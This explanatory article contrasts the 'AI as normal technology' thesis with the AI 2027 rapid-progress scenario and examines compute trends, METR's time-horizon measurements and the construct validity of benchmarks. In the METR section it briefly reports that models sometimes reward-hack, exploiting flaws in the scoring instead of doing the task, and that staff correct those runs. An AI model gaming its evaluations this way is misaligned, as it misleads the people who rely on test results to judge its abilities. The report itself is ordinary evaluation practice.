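# AI as normal technology: whether benchmark gains or slow adoption set the pace of AI progress

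## The dispute and its terms

"AI as normal technology", or the normal technology thesis, is a view about how artificial intelligence will change the economy and society, and especially how fast. People who hold it regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one used in almost every industry, like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but spread over decades, because workers, firms and laws change slowly. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

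Proponents of the opposing, rapid-progress view argue that AI systems are improving so quickly, and will soon do so much of the research behind their own improvement, that they will transform society within years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues gave this view its best-known form in *AI 2027*, a scenario released two weeks before the Princeton essay. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have contrasted the two texts ever since.

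### Three things called AI progress

Both camps expect models to keep getting better, but they disagree about what follows from that. The disagreement is easy to miss because people use "AI progress" to mean several things. Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Usefulness is what a product built around the model does for its user. Economic effect is the change in output, jobs and ways of working once many people and firms have adopted the product.

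Law shows how large the gap between benchmark scores and practical benefits can be. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score is very weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to skills that are hard to test at a computer. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A legal product might still save lawyers hours of summarising and searching. But if opposing lawyers use those hours to file more and longer arguments, clients may see little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think such arms races are common in legal services and scientific research.

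### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new products and practices spread, to trace how AI capabilities lead to economic effects. They divide development into invention and innovation. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce text and code. Innovation turns those methods into products that consumers and businesses can use.

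Adoption and diffusion come next. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Di Benedetto makes much the same distinction in the encyclopedia entry *Diffusion of Innovation*, treating diffusion as the sum of individual adoptions across a market. Narayanan and Kapoor also divide this half of the path into early adoption, when individuals learn to use the product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and norms change around it.

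Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference talk follow one example through all four stages. First, a language model can write computer code. A company then builds a code editor around the model, so that a programmer can ask for a change, review the proposal and accept or reject it. Next, individuals start to make simple apps for themselves, some of which they would once have had to buy or do without. The last stage is "extreme personalization", with software fitted to each user. To reach that stage, a firm would need not only to install an editor but also to decide who may put a home-made program into service, who is responsible when it fails, whether to keep paying for the standard package, and what to hire programmers for.

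Each stage has its own measure and, in Narayanan's account, its own speed limits.

| Stage | What changes | Example | Usual measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule | Herding of researchers around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Products and applications | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work done with and without the product | The last stretch from working model to finished product; reliability, or how consistently the system succeeds |
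| Early adoption | What individual users do | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational and legal change |

Much confusion comes from treating a measure of one stage as a measure of another. A rising benchmark score is evidence about invention. The number of people with access to a chatbot measures deployment, the act of making a capability available, but not how many of them regularly use it for productive work.

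The stages also affect one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over two decades on real roads. If so, slow adoption delays both the economic effect and the next round of products.

### What the thesis claims

Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present-day AI as a tool that people can control, and argue that comparing it to a humanlike mind does little to explain its effects on society. They predict that transformative effects will take decades, which they present as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty, to build resilience (the capacity to absorb unforeseen harms), and to avoid drastic measures aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far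 beyond human ability. They say their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

Ethan Zuckerman, a sympathetic critic, objected to the word "normal" in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) because it makes AI systems sound like earlier, understandable machines, when even their makers struggle to explain what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but was too bland to mark the contrast they wanted. Their use of "normal" still allows for large changes. In the long run, they expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as industrial machines took over most physical ones, leaving people plenty of work directing and controlling it.

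Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that a long causal chain links gains in capability to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many chances to shape the result. In their view, many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them.

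News of a disappointing model or a breakthrough should not change anyone's view of the thesis much, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even while capabilities improve quickly. They found it strange that interest in the April essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They even counted GPT-5 as a success of a kind, because it improved the product. Its automatic switching between models led many more people to use the slower "thinking" models, which had been available but largely ignored for almost a year.

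No model release can count against the thesis, which raises the question of what could. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find it almost tautological, but it does rule out large economic effects within a few years of new capabilities, before organisations have had time to change. They also say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would put the thesis in danger. In September 2025 they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened, though their main text said that the framework would hold even then. By July 2026 the exception was part of the claim itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly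 put everyone out of work.

The latest statement dates from 10 November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research group called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. It rests on four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
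- Existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but need serious reform.
- Managing the risks takes a broad set of defences. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is only one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues chart rival views by how seriously their holders take AI's potential, on the vertical axis, and bottlenecks, on the horizontal axis. Bottlenecks are the steps that limit a whole process however much the others speed up. Technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, is at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow capabilities because they too expect capabilities to decide everything. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to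 fit them are at the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, where they find few others.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing arrangements replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but also ask how drug testing could become faster, for instance by moving part of it into computer simulation.

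The chart reflects one side's view of the dispute. Few people would call their own opinion "technological determinism", and *AI 2027* does discuss bottlenecks at length. It argues that sufficiently capable AI will overcome or bypass them.

### The rapid-progress view

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project predicted that the effects of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores up to the end of 2026. After that, a feedback loop drives progress, as AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to be good at AI research. By early 2026 in the story, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster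 than they would without AI help, and a later model triples the pace. During 2027, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The group called this timeline roughly their median guess and thought that events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

Later in 2025 the team answered the Princeton essay's argument about slow adoption in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals that spend months approving a prediction tool, while the boldest users set the pace. A doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without asking the hospital. They also say that AI fits easily into existing work because it is so general and in some ways so like a human assistant. More importantly, their argument depends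 mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not by the whole economy. The laboratories face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use their newest models on their own research. In this account, once the laboratories have superintelligence, they can use it against the remaining obstacles, including red tape.

By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive within five years. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) told readers of his newsletter, in *Import AI 458*, to expect "immense change" on a scale he thinks nobody alive has experienced.

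People in this camp disagree about dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027; a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of that at about 6%, while warning that society was badly unprepared for such systems. Some who expect fast progress would still prefer a slower pace. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Clark would also welcome a coordinated global slowdown. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has said that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed the work would not prove the forecasts wrong.

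### Which links are in dispute

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk that November. Its central term is "strong AGI", which the signatories define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Even the *AI 2027* signatories broadly accept that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035.

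Both sides expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also say that high scores overstate AI's usefulness, but they disagree about how much. Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat some tests of research and programming as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

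They also disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on both the system and its surroundings, so no laboratory can produce it simply by enlarging its models. The system has to learn from the world, and can learn only as fast as real-world experience allows. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the two decades that self-driving cars took to the amount of data their software needed, and sees no reason why future systems should need so much.

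The same disagreement appears in the dispute over recursive self-improvement, where one side predicts an explosion of capability and the other expects a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to hold it back. How much the speed of diffusion matters also depends on which side is right. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to delay strong AGI if laboratories can reach it largely by themselves, but it would limit capability as well as economic effect if the systems must learn from use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a middle position is easy to find, and they expect that if their view is wrong, it will be completely wrong.

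## Growth in computing power and in the length of tasks AI completes

People who expect strong AGI within a few years base much of their case on two trends. The computing power available for AI multiplies every year, and AI systems complete longer and longer tasks. Both trends concern the invention stage, before AI is built into products and people use them. To predict a date for strong AGI from these trends, a forecaster also has to assume that they will continue and that test results carry over to ordinary work.

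### Chips, data centres and training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, publishes several growth rates that are easy to confuse. Its most quoted figure for 2026 is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but too little to rule out chance. The dip may also only be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other suppliers are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, although the number of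 chips rose by only about 65%.

The total stock of chips is also growing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the stock's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew more because newer chips run models faster than their arithmetic speed alone suggests. The 4.6-fold figure is more relevant for anyone who expects large numbers of AI workers soon.

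Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a single model, has grown faster than chip sales. The statistics website Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, puts the growth for notable models at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. The highest estimate for a single model is about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

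The largest known training runs have recently grown more slowly than their long-run rate. The previous largest in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. The maximum has not quite doubled in 14 months, whereas growth at fivefold a year would have multiplied it by more than six. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because about half of the notable models have no estimate and many of the missing ones are the newest and best. The top seven models on the chart all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so Anthropic's largest runs may be absent. Laboratories may also be using more of their chips for experiments and for running models for customers.

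Spending, by contrast, has kept growing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest single data centre, which matters for very large training runs, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

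AI laboratories cannot sustain these growth rates forever by taking a larger share of the world's chips. A company that quadruples its computing power each year while the world total grows 2.6-fold increases its share by about half annually. Epoch AI has pointed out that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers yet, so their share can still grow. After that, the whole industry would have to add computing power faster, and it already invests close to $1 trillion a year. Serving paying users also takes the same chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

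### How compute becomes capability

The oldest way to use compute to make AI more capable is to train larger models on more data. Their prediction errors then shrink quite smoothly, but each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute again. Steady progress from this source therefore requires exponential growth in compute, which is why a change in the growth rate matters so much to forecasters.

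A model can also use compute while answering. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before replying, and they often solve harder problems when allowed to write more. Laboratories train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. The method works best in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

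Researchers also use compute to run experiments, and successful experiments produce algorithms that get the same result with less compute. Epoch estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of this fall. Even so, the fall suggests that capability could keep rising for a while if chip sales slowed, although laboratories with fewer chips would run fewer experiments.

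To see the combined effect, researchers need a measure that stays useful as models improve. The best models now get almost everything right on many benchmarks within a year or two, which leaves scores little room to rise. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. A statistical model assigns each AI system a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how steeply scores on it rise with capability. It adjusts all the numbers together until they fit the known scores as well as possible. Two systems tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, as long as other systems were tested on both.

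GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

A single score does not show how a model's performance varies by subject. Lee's separate scores put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics but at 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that it ran without external tools, but it had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, which was too little for a good test. Epoch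 warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

Claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "progress has hit a wall" make sense only on a scale where each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has such a scale for AI, because every test measures capability only indirectly, and equal gains in score may reflect unequal gains in capability.

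In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the apparent pace of recent AI progress depends on the measure used. The benchmark tests how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results, while a second AI system writes all the code. Sherburn compared 20 models on eight research tasks with the best of at least two human experts per task. One measure, efficiency, is based on how much less computing the model needs than the expert to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores on the same tasks, their performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no change of pace.

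### How METR measures a time horizon

The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tried to measure AI capability in a unit people already understand, working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

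To measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI will have. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

METR then has the AI system attempt each task in six independent runs, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores most of the work. Staff also look for reward hacks, which are runs where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and they correct the scores for those runs.

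Long tasks usually defeat models more often than short ones. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%. If t is the time a person needs, the probability that the model succeeds is

P = 1/(1 + exp(-b(log2 h - log2 t)))

The values h and b are those that best fit the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b measures how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours.

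A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has about a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task and about a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Setting P to 0.8 gives the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The term b(log2 h - log2 t) must then equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes, so the model's horizon is about 12 minutes for someone who can tolerate one failure in five. At 99%, the same curve gives about 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons for real models, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result.

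AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work on its own. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

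### From an hour to a working week

In March 2025 the task suite combined very short software tasks that METR wrote for it, a larger collection called HCAST, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary for general readers, cautioned that models still could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that the results' link to real-world impact was unclear.

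By January 2026, METR's test suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models since 2024, it was 89 days. The trend became steeper because the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

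| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
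| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from the January revision. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who had joined METR by then, warned readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval around that estimate covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days.

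The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly everything in the suite, its 50% point lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Small choices in the analysis then began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that stops fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

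The January suite therefore cannot measure the newest models. In November 2026, METR replaced it with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the new suite to assess public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the figure of a week deserves at least as much caution as Cotra gave to 12 hours.

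### The people behind the timings

METR's graph depends on how long people take to complete each task. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. METR acknowledges that someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, and concludes that an eight-hour horizon does not correspond to eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

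METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite and had estimated the others, so the top of the scale, where all the recent models fall, is partly guesswork.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

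ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the slope and has asked METR for the data to do so. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and growth in AI horizons would look slower than it was.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well.

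Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4, which started at 3.5 minutes, looks fast because it crossed this easier range. The same result makes the later growth more impressive, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range. The recent gains therefore remain after Fithian's correction.

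### Clean tasks and messy ones

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The tasks behind the graph are much narrower than those workers' jobs. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR chose such tasks so that people and AI systems could be compared fairly and a program could score the results. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that no program can score. METR accepts this description. Its own studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

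METR argues in its defence that the trend matters more than the level. The 2025 paper found no sign that progress was slower on its messier tasks. When METR later estimated horizons in other domains, it again found roughly exponential growth, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so one model might complete hours-long tasks in one field but only seconds-long tasks in another. These findings answer the complaint that progress is confined to code, but they do not help an employer who wants to know what a model can do in a particular office, and they leave out work that nobody can turn into a scored test.

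The November suite partly covers such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its own researchers graded the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR now calls newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier it placed models "clearly below the bar". A scale with so few steps cannot yield a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the weak results did not surprise him.

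They are hard to reconcile with TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts at a kind of research judgement. One likely reason is that TasteVal sets the problem in advance and gives every attempt a numerical score. A model can be good at reaching a set target but poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

### From the trend to a forecast

*AI 2027* calls METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" and relies on the trend for its scenario. Sydney Von Arx of METR, however, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, as quoted by the journalist Thompson.

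Forecasts of when AI will complete much longer tasks depend mostly on the doubling time and on whether the doubling continues. Errors in the starting point matter less because exponential growth soon makes up for them. Suppose the best model completes 40-hour tasks half the time. To reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, its horizon must grow 50-fold, or by 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and a little over three years at the older pace of seven months. If the model's true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, the date would come only about four months later at the faster pace.

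METR tried other curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a definite date. It rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing. But METR also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit so far cannot exclude a later plateau. Limits on the supply of compute could cause one. If horizons have grown quickly because laboratories multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning, the pace may drop once that spending can grow only as fast as their total budget.

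Forecasters who followed the graph closely have guessed both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that. Progress was faster in 2025, with a doubling time of about 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no great jump. Cotra then guessed too low. In January 2026 she gave 24 hours as her median for the end of the year and 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and in the autumn the horizon reached a working week, close to her 80th percentile.

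The sharpest criticism of the forecasts concerns whether test results carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own employees give to AI. He used the 80% level and derived the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he calculated a METR horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

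Much of this gap is to be expected given METR's own warnings, since employees' tasks are messier and draw on knowledge the model lacks. Naam's figures also rest on a conversion from one index to another, and he discusses the objections that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be far ahead. Even a 133-fold gap would weaken the rapid-progress view only to a limited degree if it stayed constant. It equals about seven doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work would trail performance on the tests by roughly two years.

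A growing gap would be far more serious, because horizons would be doubling more slowly on real work than on tests, and the delay would lengthen every year. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. But four months at one company is a short record, and the same pattern could appear if employees gave the assistant harder tasks as it improved, as people tend to do.

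## What a benchmark score measures

The gap Naam reported between METR's horizons and everyday work at AI companies is a recent case of an old problem. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s to deal with this problem when testing qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models and ask how far a benchmark score supports a claim about the ability it is meant to measure.

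According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly treat benchmark scores and capabilities as the same thing, so a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Raji, Bender and colleagues had already objected to this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), arguing that no benchmark can measure ability in general because every dataset is limited and specific.

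### From a score to a job

To conclude from "this model scores 90%" that "this model can do the job", a reader needs four things:

- a definition of the skill that the job requires;
- test tasks that are a fair sample of that skill;
- a scoring rule that gives credit for success and for nothing else;
- evidence that systems with higher scores also do better outside the test.

GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics word problems, does fairly well on this list. It tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with varied problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also test reading comprehension, and a model that reasons well will still fail if it misreads the question.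 Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

A benchmark's questions can be unrepresentative even if none of them leaked into a model's training data. The AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model calculates with large numbers, which is harder for language models.

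In a review involving 29 experts, Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% included tasks chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These figures describe how carefully researchers build benchmarks, but a carelessly built benchmark can still rank models roughly correctly. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

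### What the bar exam leaves out

Half of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is multiple choice. The other half consists of essays and short exercises that simulate legal tasks. The ABA Journal reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against a human average of 68%.

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traced the claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of candidates to a table of results from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than other candidates. The table below gives the paper's estimates for fairer comparison groups.

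| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | just below the median | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 did best on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. On the written half, which is closer to a lawyer's work, it did worse than most people who pass. The written result is also uncertain, because two of the researchers who ran the experiment graded the essays themselves, with input from colleagues, and the re-evaluation found that their method differed from the official one.

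The Princeton essay attributes the pattern to language models' strength at retrieving and applying memorised information. Human candidates sit the exam without books, but a model has absorbed much of the relevant text in training, so its exam is close to open-book. The exam also covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, so a candidate who masters it still has to learn the rules that apply to a real client.

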